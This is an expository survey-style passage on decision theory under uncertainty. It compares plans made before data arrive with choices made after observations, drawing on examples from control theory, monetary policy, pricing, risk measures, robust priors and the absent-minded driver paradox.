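The first term pushes the particle back towards zero, and the second offsets the drift, with less effort as the end approaches. For a Normal prior with mean zero and variance σ², Fefferman and colleagues prove that the optimal Bayesian policy uses the same formula with the posterior mean of a in place of a. That mean is ξ/(t + 1/σ²), where ξ is the particle's position minus the total push so far. The posterior variance, 1/(t + 1/σ²), falls at the same rate whatever the controller does. The policy has no separate phases for learning and control.

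### What a plan predicts about later decisions

Certainty equivalence also means that a plan made at the start predicts what the controller will do on average. Kitagawa and Martinalli show this in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* for a central bank that sets an interest rate over several quarters. In their version, each change in the rate surprises the private sector. The bank can commit to a whole path at the start or re-optimise each quarter after seeing the latest shocks.

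If the bank knows how the economy responds, its initial plan equals the expected path under re-optimisation, and re-optimising is the best policy. As with the investor, ignoring future revisions does not make the bank's choice of today's rate worse, because that rate can't change how much the bank will gain from them.

Uncertainty about the response changes both results. Kitagawa and Martinalli demonstrate this with two periods. Let H measure the squared effect of the rate on the bank's targets, and let g be that effect multiplied by the gap to be closed. Write E₀ for an average over what the bank believes at the start and E₁ for an average over its posterior after the first period. The second rate in the initial plan and the expected second rate of the bank that re-optimises are, respectively,

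$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g]}{\mathbb{E}_0[H]}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\,\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_1[g]}{\mathbb{E}_1[H]}\right]$$

The plan uses a ratio of means, while the expected later decision is a mean of ratios. The two are equal if the first period's data can't change the bank's estimate of H, but not in general. In the small version of Brainard's problem, the plan is 0.8, but a policymaker who will learn θ before acting will choose 1.33 on average. The plan is the best choice if it can't be revised, but it is a poor forecast of what a policymaker who can revise it will do.

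Both banks set the same rate in the first period because they solve the same problem before any new data arrive. The fully adaptive bank generally sets a different one. The further the bank moves the rate from where its usual behaviour would have put it, the more the economy's reaction reveals about the size of the effect. The value of adapting the second rate therefore depends on the first rate, and only the fully adaptive bank takes this into account. Kitagawa and Martinalli don't estimate how large this motive is.

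One application of the one-time planning method is to US monetary policy at the beginning of 2006. Using data up to the end of 2005, the planner chooses a federal funds rate for each of the next eight quarters, aiming to keep output at its potential and inflation at 2%. The plug-in path treats the estimated effects as exact, while the Bayes path minimises expected loss under the posterior.

| Path | Posterior expected loss |
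|---|---|
| Bayes | 55.3 |
| Plug-in | 66.2 |
| Path actually followed | 67.9 |

The plug-in path is erratic. It rises from a starting rate of about 4% to 15.2% in the second quarter, falls for three quarters and reaches 16.2% in the seventh. Kitagawa and Martinalli explain that it exploits any apparent influence on the targets, even one that is imprecisely estimated. The Bayes path is smoother and more moderate. But both paths require large surprises quarter after quarter, and the private sector would probably stop being surprised.

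The Bayes path must have the lowest loss in the table because it minimises loss under the same posterior used to score the paths, so simulations provide a better comparison. When Kitagawa and Martinalli drew the true effects from the posterior and simulated new estimates, a Bayes rule had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for at least 95.1% of the draws. In the version with surprise changes, the plug-in rule's median regret was almost eight times the Bayes rule's. These simulations test the benefit of allowing for present uncertainty, but not sequential learning, because the policymaker chooses the whole path at the start and never revises it.

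### Settling on the wrong action

An agent can stop learning before it has found the best action, which economists call *incomplete learning*. In the machine problem, even the fully adaptive agent abandons a good machine that happens to lose on the first play. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with two prices may permanently settle on the worse one. Easley and Kiefer found in 1988 that a Bayesian controller's beliefs eventually converge, but not necessarily to the truth.

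A seller can get stuck at the wrong price. Suppose expected sales at price p are 1 − p and production is free, so the best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. But the seller is nearly certain that expected sales are 1.2 − 1.5p, so it charges 0.4 and expects to sell 0.6. Its average sales are 0.6, because the believed and true demand curves cross at that price. It earns 0.24 on average and sees no evidence that its beliefs are wrong.

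The seller could discover the error by charging a different price, but it expects this to be costly. It thinks a price of 0.5 would earn only 0.225. Learning would also be slow. If sales have noise with variance 1, the seller would have to charge 0.5 for about 1,600 periods before the gap between predicted and actual average sales reached two standard errors.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that planning ahead doesn't solve this problem. The agent has a Normal prior over the intercept and slope of a line, chooses a point on it each period, and values the information each choice will bring. In the pricing problem, for every discount factor below one and almost every true demand curve, the seller's estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one.

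The proof relies on the fact that a price adds to the precision of the estimated slope roughly in proportion to the squared difference between that price and the average of past prices. As the seller's beliefs settle, its prices settle too, and the squared differences shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The seller could keep the differences large by experimenting, but when its beliefs are precise, a slightly better estimate of the slope is worth very little, and a seller that discounts the future won't give up enough profit to get it.

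The seller's policy is still optimal by both standards. Kaji and colleagues show that any policy with a positive chance of learning such a demand curve completely has a lower ex-ante value. The seller can work out in advance that its estimate will end up wrong, so an agent's failure to learn the truth is not evidence that it planned badly. The result changes only if the seller cares about long-run average profit without discounting, in which case a policy that learns the true demand curve and moves to the best price is optimal.

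The theorem doesn't give the size of the error in the final estimate. In simulations with a true slope of −1, a discount factor of 0.6 and priors concentrated near wrong slopes, the median final slope estimates were −1.57 and −0.66. If the seller's intercept and price adjust as they do in the simple case, these errors cost only 4% to 5% of the best possible profit.

Agents that don't plan to learn can get stuck in the same way. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves a similar result for decision rules that respond smoothly to beliefs, including rules that maximise immediate reward. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) considers a company that pays customers to reduce their electricity use. A numerical study in the paper suggests that the company's prices can settle at the wrong level if it plugs in current estimates.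 However, *A Primal-dual Learning Algorithm for Personalized Dynamic Pricing with an Inventory Constraint* (2018) cites work by Keskin and Zeevi showing that plugging in estimates this way, known as certainty-equivalent control, may or may not lead to incomplete learning.

Wieland's work on monetary policy, which Kaji and colleagues discuss, shows that optimal experimentation can be useful even when learning is incomplete. Such experimentation improved both learning and economic stability compared with a policy without it.

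### Control without a prior

There may be no reliable prior for the drift a, so Fefferman and colleagues also look for policies that minimise the worst-case regret over all values of a. One of their measures of regret is the ratio of the controller's expected cost to that of an opponent who knows a.

Their solution is still Bayesian. Suppose the optimal policy for some prior has the same regret at every a. Any other policy must have at least as high a cost at some a, because otherwise its average cost under that prior would be lower. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least as large. For each time horizon, Fefferman and colleagues find the variance of a Normal prior that makes the ratio constant. The resulting policy's cost is never more than 17% above the informed opponent's, and the difference disappears over very short and very long horizons.

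If regret is instead measured as the difference between the two costs, the best policy is the limit of Bayesian policies as the prior variance goes to infinity. The controller must first watch the particle for a while without acting, because the regret would otherwise be infinite. A third measure is how much the opponent's cost of force would have to rise for the uninformed controller to match the opponent's total cost at every a. In the hardest case, with a horizon of about 2, the increase is roughly 30%.

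These losses are small partly because the controller can learn the drift without probing. In the particle problem of Carruth and colleagues, the unknown a multiplies the particle's position, so the controller can learn more about a when the particle is far from the origin. The controller's pushes affect where the particle goes and so how quickly the controller learns. If a lies in a known interval, Carruth and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is again Bayesian, under the same technical assumption as their other results. Its prior puts all its weight on finitely many values of a, exactly those at which the policy's regret is largest. If a could be any real number, they can still find policies whose worst-case regret is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

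A controller needs to probe when the effect of its actions is unknown. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) develops a controller for this problem that plans for the worst case and needs no prior. In one simulation of an unstable system, the controller does nothing for the first three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises its action for one step and quickly learns the effect.

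Carruth and colleagues consider the simplest such problem in continuous time:

$$dq=au\,dt+dW$$

where a is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the controller doesn't know which way its pushes will move the particle. They conjecture that this problem has no optimal policy, because in some situations the controller would want to push infinitely hard to learn a at once. A push of force u for a time τ costs u²τ in effort, and the evidence it provides about a also depends only on u²τ. A stronger, shorter push therefore provides the same evidence for the same effort, but sooner and while moving the particle less. However hard the controller pushes, it could do slightly better by pushing harder for a shorter time.

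## Risk penalties, average constraints and several priors

The ex-ante and conditional standards agree when the agent maximises a plain average of rewards. But the people who set an agent's objective often care about more than the average, and may want to penalise risk, cap the rate of harm or allow for doubts about the prior. Such objectives can link the choices after different observations, so the best overall plan may not take the action that looks best after each observation.

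### A penalty for variance

Suppose an agent will receive good or bad news about θ, each with probability 1/2. After good news it can take a reward of 10 or 6, and after bad news it gets nothing. Its objective is the mean reward minus 0.2 times the variance.

| Choice after good news | Mean | Variance | Score before the news | Score after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 6 | 3 | 9 | 1.2 | 6 |
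| Take 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

Before the news, the agent should plan to take 6. After good news it faces no more uncertainty, so it should take 10.

The law of total variance shows where the conflict comes from. If R is the reward and x the observation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big)$$

Only the second term links the agent's choices after different observations. In the example, the conditional variances are all zero, so the whole penalty comes from the gap between the reward after good news and the zero reward after bad news. The agent no longer faces that gap once the good news has arrived.

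The plan to take 6 is odd because it gives up 4 after good news and gains nothing after bad news. It still scores better because unusually good outcomes also increase variance, which is penalised as risk. Risk aversion alone doesn't produce this conflict. The stock market investor with γ = 5 was strongly risk averse, but the standards agreed because the investor maximised an average of utilities.

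One can also write the variance as the smallest average squared distance from a fixed number m, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)=\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\big[R-0.2\,(R-m)^2\big]$$

For any fixed m, the expression on the right is a plain average, so the agreement theorem applies to it. The best plan has m = 3. If the agent keeps m = 3 after good news, taking 6 scores 6 − 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 and taking 10 scores 10 − 0.2 × 49 = 0.2, so it keeps to its plan. It abandons the plan only if it resets m to match its new expectations.

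### The worst part of the distribution

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes. It doesn't penalise unexpectedly high rewards, but ex-ante and conditional optimality can still conflict under it. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely and α is 1/2. After good news the agent gets 20. After bad news it can take a sure 4 or a gamble that pays 10 or 2 with equal probability. Before the news, the worst half of outcomes are those that follow bad news, so planning to gamble gives a CVaR of 6 and planning to take the sure reward gives 4. After bad news, the gamble's CVaR is only 2, so the sure 4 is better.

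Before the news, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that can follow bad news. The plan's CVaR is therefore the mean reward after bad news, which is 6 for the gamble and 4 for the sure payment. After bad news, the worst half of the gamble is the payment of 2, so the sure 4 is better. The agent therefore plans to gamble after bad news but prefers the sure payment once the bad news arrives. Neither choice is plainly foolish, unlike the plan to take 6 in the variance example.

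CVaR also has a form that is a plain average once one number is fixed:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_q\Big\{\,q-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(q-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The value q = 10 is one of the best for the plan to gamble. If the agent keeps penalising shortfalls below 10 after bad news, it expects a shortfall of 4 from the gamble and 6 from the sure payment, so it gambles as planned.

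Keeping the old m or q has a drawback, because both numbers depend on what would have happened after other news. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, cite a requirement from Alexander Shapiro, who works on risk-averse planning: optimal decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. An agent that sticks to its original plan in these examples violates that requirement.

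### Binding oneself or planning around later choices

Economists found the same conflict in the study of saving, where the way people discount the future can lead them to revise their plans as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two responses. People can bind themselves to the original plan or, if they can't, choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz called the second response consistent planning.

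In the variance example, suppose the agent can also stop before the news and receive a sure 1. An agent that can bind itself declines, commits to taking 6 and scores 1.2. A consistent planner foresees that it would take 10 after good news, which scores 0 when evaluated before the news, so it accepts the sure 1. An agent that wrongly expects to stick to its plan declines the sure 1, then takes 10 after good news and so scores 0.

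*Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) derives the consistent plan for an investor who trades off the mean and variance of final wealth. Earlier work had found only short-sighted policies or policies that assume commitment. As a simple example, suppose θ is known, the interest rate is zero, and the investor maximizes the mean of final wealth minus γ/2 times its variance.

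The committed investor keeps a fixed wealth target, X₀ + e^{θ²T}/γ, and holds stock in proportion to the distance still to go. They therefore sell after gains and buy after losses. A consistent planner holds a constant amount of money in stock. Since later holdings won't depend on wealth, today's gains and losses don't affect later ones, and the planner can weigh each moment's return against its own variance. A third investor makes a new committed plan at every moment and follows only its first step. With θ = 0.4 and T = 10, the scores are:

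| Investor | Amount in stock at time t | Score above initial wealth, times 2γ |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | (θ/σ)(target − X_t) | 3.95 |
| Consistent planner | θ/(γσ) | 1.60 |
| Holds no stock | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps making new committed plans | θe^{θ²(T−t)}/(γσ) | −3.86 |

The investor who keeps making new plans does worse than one who never buys stock. An investor committed to one plan starts with a large position because they will reduce it after gains, but the investor who replans sets a new target each time and never makes those reductions.

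Björk and Murgoci (2014), in *A theory of Markovian time-inconsistent stochastic control in discrete time*, extend consistent planning to a general class of problems. They treat the decision maker at each step as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating given what the later players will do. With finitely many steps, one can look for such a plan by working backward from the last player.

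Equilibrium needs a more careful definition in continuous time, because a player who controls the system only for an instant has no effect on it. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, let the player deviate for a short period h and require that the gain per unit of time not be positive as h shrinks to zero. They warn that this condition may not distinguish a maximum from other stationary points, and that a problem may have several equilibria with different values.

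They also prove that each of these problems has an equivalent ordinary control problem with no inconsistency. In the portfolio case, for example, the consistent planner holds exactly what an investor with the utility −e^{−γX} would hold, so an observer who saw only the trades couldn't tell whether the investor was planning around their own later choices or maximising expected utility.

### Limits that hold on average

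Designers often limit a harm instead of penalizing it. Suppose a rule caps an agent's average harm rate at 4%. A warning signal appears with probability 0.1. A profitable but risky action causes harm with probability 0.4 if the signal has appeared and never otherwise. An agent that always takes the risky action has an average harm rate of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so it meets the cap, but anyone it affects after a signal faces a 40% risk of harm.

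A cap on the conditional harm rate after every history would rule this out, since the agent would have to avoid the risky action after a signal. But what this cap allows depends on what the agent observes. If the agent never saw the signal, the harm rate given its history would always be 4%, and it could take the risky action every time. Under this cap, the agent would therefore earn more by not looking at the signal, even though the same people would be harmed as under the average cap.

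An average cap can also make an agent too strict at a particular history. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under such a cap may not be optimal at later states. As Chong and colleagues describe the example, the system starts by moving to one of two places with equal probability. In one, the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. In the other, it chooses between earning $10 a step and earning $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

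Choosing $20 would give an average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is above the cap, so the agent must plan to choose $10. An agent that started at the decision point would choose $20, because 10% is below the cap. The plan is stricter at that point because the average includes time the system would have spent in bad states it can no longer reach.

Chong and colleagues show that the plan remains optimal at the decision point if the cap there is set to what remains of the original cap. The unavoidable bad states use up 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points, leaving 2.5. Since the agent reaches the decision point half the time, the cap there is 2.5% / 0.5 = 5%. Their proof adds a penalty for violations to the reward and uses the same penalty at every state the agent can reach. This penalty has the same role as m and q in the risk measures.

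They also give an example in which the remaining cap is far too loose. Someone wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30%. If they don't win the lottery and don't buy a yacht, they are below that limit. If they do win, squandering the money makes life more enjoyable but also makes them more likely to end up broke. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, even being broke all the time afterwards would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the average, so the best plan is to squander the winnings.

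Haviv's remedy is to require the long-run share of time in bad states to stay below the cap with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan had studied such constraints in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* and found that they often permit different policies than average constraints do. Haviv's requirement would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money, but no policy can satisfy it in his own example, because half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states.

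Chong and colleagues propose constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent would then face the 12.5% cap when it makes its decision and would choose $20 under both standards. This removes the conflict by relaxing the original limit, since the system would spend 15% of its time in bad states on average. If the limit is meant to protect people from total harm, they would lose some of that protection.

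### The worst prior before and after the data

An agent may not trust any single prior. It can instead work with a set Γ of priors and judge a policy by its value under the worst one. With one observation x, one action and several priors p, the agent can apply this idea before or after seeing the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\Gamma}\ \sum_x P_p(x)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r(x,\pi(x),\theta)\mid x\big]\qquad\text{or, after each }x,\qquad \max_a\ \min_{p\in\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[r(x,a,\theta)\mid x\big]$$

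A Γ-minimax rule minimises the largest expected loss over a set Γ of priors before the data are seen, and a conditional Γ-minimax rule minimises the largest posterior expected loss afterwards. The two rules agree if Γ contains one prior. If it contains several, the conditional rule can use a different worst prior for each observation, while the ex-ante rule has to use the same prior for all of them.

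In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) consider an agent that must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if it is wrong. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another variable, X, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

Before seeing X, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever X is, for an expected loss of 1/3. After seeing that X = 0, the probability that Y = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as the agent knows, so by the conditional standard it should flip a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. The same is true if X = 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will change its mind, and it would accept up to 1/6 more expected loss to avoid seeing X.

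The worst cases for the two observations can't both be true. If Y were always 0 after either value of X, Y would always be 0, but the agent knows it is 0 only a third of the time. An agent that plans separately after each observation therefore guards against a combination of worst cases that it knows is impossible.

Statisticians call it *dilation* when an observation widens the range of possible probabilities in this way. Peter Walley's example is a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second will land heads is 1/2. After the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable description of what the observer knows, but it causes trouble when the observer also plans for the worst case.

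Grünwald and Halpern defend both rules by describing each as the agent's equilibrium strategy in a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. The ex-ante rule is the equilibrium strategy when the bookie has to pick before anyone sees X, and the conditional rule is the equilibrium strategy when the bookie picks after seeing X. They see no real inconsistency, since an agent that knows which game it is playing can use the same rule throughout. In the second game, seeing X can leave the agent worse off because the bookie sees it too.

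In the first game, the agent's strategy is also the best reply to a single distribution formed from the bookie's choices. For the prediction problem, this distribution makes X and Y independent. An agent that adopts it at the start and then applies Bayes' rule keeps predicting 1. If several actions are equally good under this distribution, the agent must also choose among them as the plan does. The conflict arises only when the agent picks a new worst distribution after each observation.

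### Extrapolating from a trial

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares the two rules in a more practical problem. A policymaker has trial results from one population and must decide what share of another population to treat. The trial estimates the average effect μ with a Normal error of standard deviation σ. The effect in the target population, μ*, may differ from μ by up to k, and no amount of trial data can reveal the difference.

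Every prior in their set makes μ equally likely to be μ₀ or −μ₀, where the policymaker chooses μ₀. The set allows any belief about μ* that keeps it within k of μ. They measure regret relative to someone who knows μ*. Let μ₀ = 0.5 and k = 1. If μ is 0.5, then μ* lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Treating a share a of the population has a regret of 1.5(1 − a) if μ* is 1.5, and of 0.5a if μ* is −0.5. These are equal at a = 0.75, so treating 75% minimises the worst-case regret when μ is 0.5.

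By the conditional standard, the policymaker should treat 75% of people after a positive estimate and 25% after a negative one, however large the estimate and however precise the trial. Before the data are seen, only the average share treated at each μ matters. Suppose σ is 1 and the policymaker treats everyone after a positive estimate and no one after a negative one. When μ is 0.5, the estimate has the wrong sign 31% of the time, so this rule treats 69% of people on average. Since that is already below 75%, treating fewer people after a positive estimate would only increase the worst-case regret.

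If σ is 0.5, the estimate has the right sign 84% of the time, and the same rule treats too many people on average when μ is 0.5. The policymaker should then treat slightly fewer people. Many rules achieve this equally well, and the table includes one that depends only on the sign of the estimate.

| σ | Rule | Share treated after a positive estimate | Share treated after a negative estimate | Worst-case regret before the data |
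|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ex-ante | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 1 | Conditional | 75% | 25% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | Ex-ante | 87% | 13% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | Conditional | 75% | 25% | 0.49 |

When the policymaker may treat part of the population, the two rules agree only if μ₀ is at least k, so that μ and μ* can't have opposite signs. If the policymaker has to treat everyone or no one, the conditional rule always follows the sign of the estimate, and the ex-ante rule does too when the trial is imprecise, as with σ = 1. But if μ₀ is below k, a large enough trial makes the two rules disagree.

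With a single prior, a policymaker never needs to randomise by treating a share of the population chosen by lot. Expected regret is linear in the share treated, so treating everyone or no one is among the best choices. Worst-case regret is the larger of two such linear functions, and its minimum can lie where they cross. This holds both before and after seeing the data, so randomising can be optimal under both rules. Randomising helps only if the adversary in the imagined game must choose before learning the result of the draw.

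Aradillas Fernández and colleagues don't recommend either rule, but some of their results count against the conditional rule. Its regret doesn't shrink to zero as the true effect in the trial population grows, because it always leaves a fixed share of people without the better option. When μ₀ is small and k is large, some other rule has a lower worst-case regret at every value of μ.

Che, Li and Luo (2026) defend the ex-ante rule more directly in *Learning Against Nature*. Their agent tries to learn from n signals which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal is correct with the same unknown probability, between 1/2 and 1. Regret is the squared distance between the agent's belief and the belief of an observer who knows this probability.

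After one signal, the informed observer could be anywhere between 50% and 100% sure of the state it indicates, so the agent should be 75% sure. An agent that reconsiders the worst accuracy after each set of results can never be more than 75% sure. Even after 99 of 100 signals have pointed the same way, the informed observer could still be only 50% sure, because the signals might be worthless. For this agent, the number of signals therefore makes no difference to worst-case regret.

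Che and colleagues object that the quality of a data source is unknown but stable, and can't change in response to the source's earlier results. An agent that plans against one fixed accuracy before seeing the data eventually learns the true state if the signals are informative, though more slowly than the informed observer. Its worst-case regret never reaches zero, because for any number of signals, some accuracy is close enough to 1/2 to leave the agent unsure of the state.

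The conditional rule is often easier to compute, and the agent doesn't have to consider observations it didn't make. It is also the right rule if an opponent can respond to the same information, as in Grünwald and Halpern's second game.

### What rectangular sets cost

One way to make the rules agree is to enlarge the set of priors. Economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the conflict disappears if the set is *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every prior that combines one member's probabilities for the observations with conditional probabilities that can come from a different member after each observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with a rectangular set, every rule that is optimal after the data is also optimal before it. The converse holds if every member gives every observation a positive probability.

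Enlarging the set can discard much of what the agent knew. In the prediction problem, the enlarged set contains every joint distribution of X and Y, including those in which Y is always 0, so the agent loses the one fact it had, that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It now flips a coin to predict Y before seeing the data as well as after, and its guaranteed loss rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

This drawback is especially clear when the hidden parameter is fixed. Suppose the agent in the machine problem knows only that θ is either 0.8 in both rounds or 0.2 in both rounds. A rectangular set of distributions for the two results must also include the distribution of a machine that wins with probability 0.8 in round one, then with probability 0.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. No machine with a fixed θ behaves like this, since a win in round one makes a win in round two less likely.

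Some sets of priors don't need to be enlarged. If the agent's priors put the probability that the machine is good between 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.4 is the worst prior for every policy, both at the start and after any result. The agent can behave like a Bayesian with a prior of 0.4, and the two rules agree even though the set isn't rectangular.

### Weighing the priors instead of taking the worst

Planning for the worst prior ignores all the others. The *smooth ambiguity* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, gives each prior p a weight w(p) and scores a policy by

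$$\sum_p w(p)\,\varphi\big(J_p(\pi)\big)$$

where J_p(π) is the policy's expected reward under p and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected reward under the weighted average of the priors. If φ bends downward, the agent dislikes policies whose value varies a lot from one prior to another.

The curvature of φ brings back the conflict between ex-ante and conditional optimality. Suppose θ is either A or B, and φ is the square root. There are two equally weighted priors, one assigning probability 1 to A and the other assigning probability 1 to B. A coin is tossed independently of θ. After tails, the agent gets 8 if θ is A and 0 if θ is B. After heads, it chooses between a sure 4 and a hedge that pays 1 if θ is A and 7 if θ is B.

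| Choice after heads | Expected reward before the toss if θ = A | If θ = B | Score before the toss | Score after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Hedge | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

Before the toss, the hedge is better because it offsets the risk in the tails branch. After heads, that risk is gone, so the sure payment is better.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2016), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, keep the original plan optimal by changing how the agent updates its weights. Their "smooth rule" multiplies the usual Bayesian weight on each prior by

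$$\frac{\varphi'(\text{expected reward under that prior before the observation})}{\varphi'(\text{expected reward under that prior after it})}$$

For the hedge, this gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75 after heads. The hedge then scores 2.23 and the sure payment still scores 2.00, so the agent keeps to its plan. If φ is a straight line, the ratio is 1 and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Hanany and colleagues prove that if a strategy is optimal at the start and at every later stage under some system of beliefs, it is also optimal under beliefs that follow the smooth rule.

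The agent's weights no longer depend only on evidence. In the example, it ends up treating B as three times as likely as A after a coin toss that gave no information about θ. The extra weight on B comes from its earlier wish to hedge.

### Changing the prior only once

Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, choose the ex-ante worst case, even though this means ordinary dynamic programming can't solve their problem. The controller starts with a baseline prior for θ. An adversary may replace it once, at time zero, with any prior whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline is at most δ. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The system's dynamics for each value of θ stay the same.

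Standard robust control lets the adversary interfere again at every moment, which preserves dynamic programming but leads to very cautious policies. In the machine problem, suppose the baseline probability that the machine is good is 0.5, and the adversary can lower it by 0.1. If the adversary can do this only once, at the start, the probability begins at 0.4 and rises to 0.73 after a win. If it can do so again after the win, the probability falls back to 0.63. The adversary can repeat this after every win, undoing some of what the agent has learned.

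To score a policy against the worst prior, one doesn't have to search through all the permitted priors. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case value is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{-\lambda\delta-\lambda\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[e^{-J(\pi,\theta)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

where the expectation uses the baseline prior and J(π, θ) is the policy's value at θ. This replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. For a fixed λ, the expectation scores the policy in the same way as a smooth ambiguity model with φ(z) = −e^{−z/λ}, so low values at some θ count heavily.

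Their algorithm repeatedly simulates the current policy at many values of θ to find the best λ, then holds λ fixed and adjusts the policy to raise the score. They report that the resulting policies protect against a wrong prior without being excessively cautious, both in a simulated control problem and in a portfolio problem with real data.

A small change to the prior can change the best policy. In the original machine problem, the fully adaptive policy is only 0.015 better on average than taking the safe option twice. If the adversary can lower the probability of a good machine from 0.5 to just below 0.483, taking the safe option twice has the higher worst-case value. A δ of about 0.0006 is enough to allow this shift.

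## Forgetful agents and agents whose policy is predicted

The agreement theorem assumes that the agent remembers its history and that its plan affects rewards only through the actions it takes. If either assumption fails, even an agent with a single prior and no penalty for risk can prefer one course of action beforehand and another when the time comes.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning the trip home from a bar. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

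The driver therefore has to use the same rule at both exits. If they continue with probability p at each, their expected payoff is

$$J(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, so the driver gains by randomising. Isbell had shown in 1957 that randomising can help a lone maximiser of expected payoff only when the same decision may come up twice without the agent knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of forgetting *absentmindedness*.

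Now suppose the driver is at an exit and reconsiders. Under the plan, they reach the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five exits they meet are first exits. They therefore believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first. If they choose a new p for this exit and any later one, they expect

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac{2}{5}\,(4-3p)$$

The best choice is now p = 1/3, which has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who used p = 1/3 on every trip would average only 1.

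The driver would abandon the new rule too, because a driver who exits more often should be more confident that they are at the first exit. The only rule they wouldn't abandon on reconsidering is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated beforehand. The driver has learned nothing that could justify the change, since they knew at the bar that they would reach an exit.

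### Choosing only at the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and has to take their behaviour at the other exit as given. If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the two actions are worth

$$\text{exit: }\ \tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4=1.6\qquad\quad \text{continue: }\ \tfrac{3}{5}\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1\Big)+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1=1.6$$

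The driver is indifferent, so they have no reason to depart from the plan.

The slope of J shows why this works. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second exit, which the driver reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting. The total effect of raising p is therefore (4 − 3p) − 3p, which is zero at p = 2/3. A driver who chooses one p for this exit and any later one counts the loss at the second exit twice, first as a consequence of the choice at the first exit and then as a consequence of the choice at the second. The total is then (4 − 3p) − 3p − 3p = 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

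Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that the driver need not treat a change of mind as a one-off event, since identical circumstances may arise at the next exit. They imagine a driver who can, at any exit, replace the current rule with a program that decides there and at any later exit. Installing a program with p = 1/3 at an exit seems to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

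That calculation is correct if the driver has never used the option before, but the option changes the problem. A program installed at the first exit is still running at the second, so it acts as a small memory. A driver who keeps p = 2/3 but installs the program a quarter of the time averages 1.375, which is more than the 4/3 available without it. With this plan, the driver at an exit is again indifferent between installing the program and not. The conflict arose because the plan made at the bar left out an option that the driver had at the exit.

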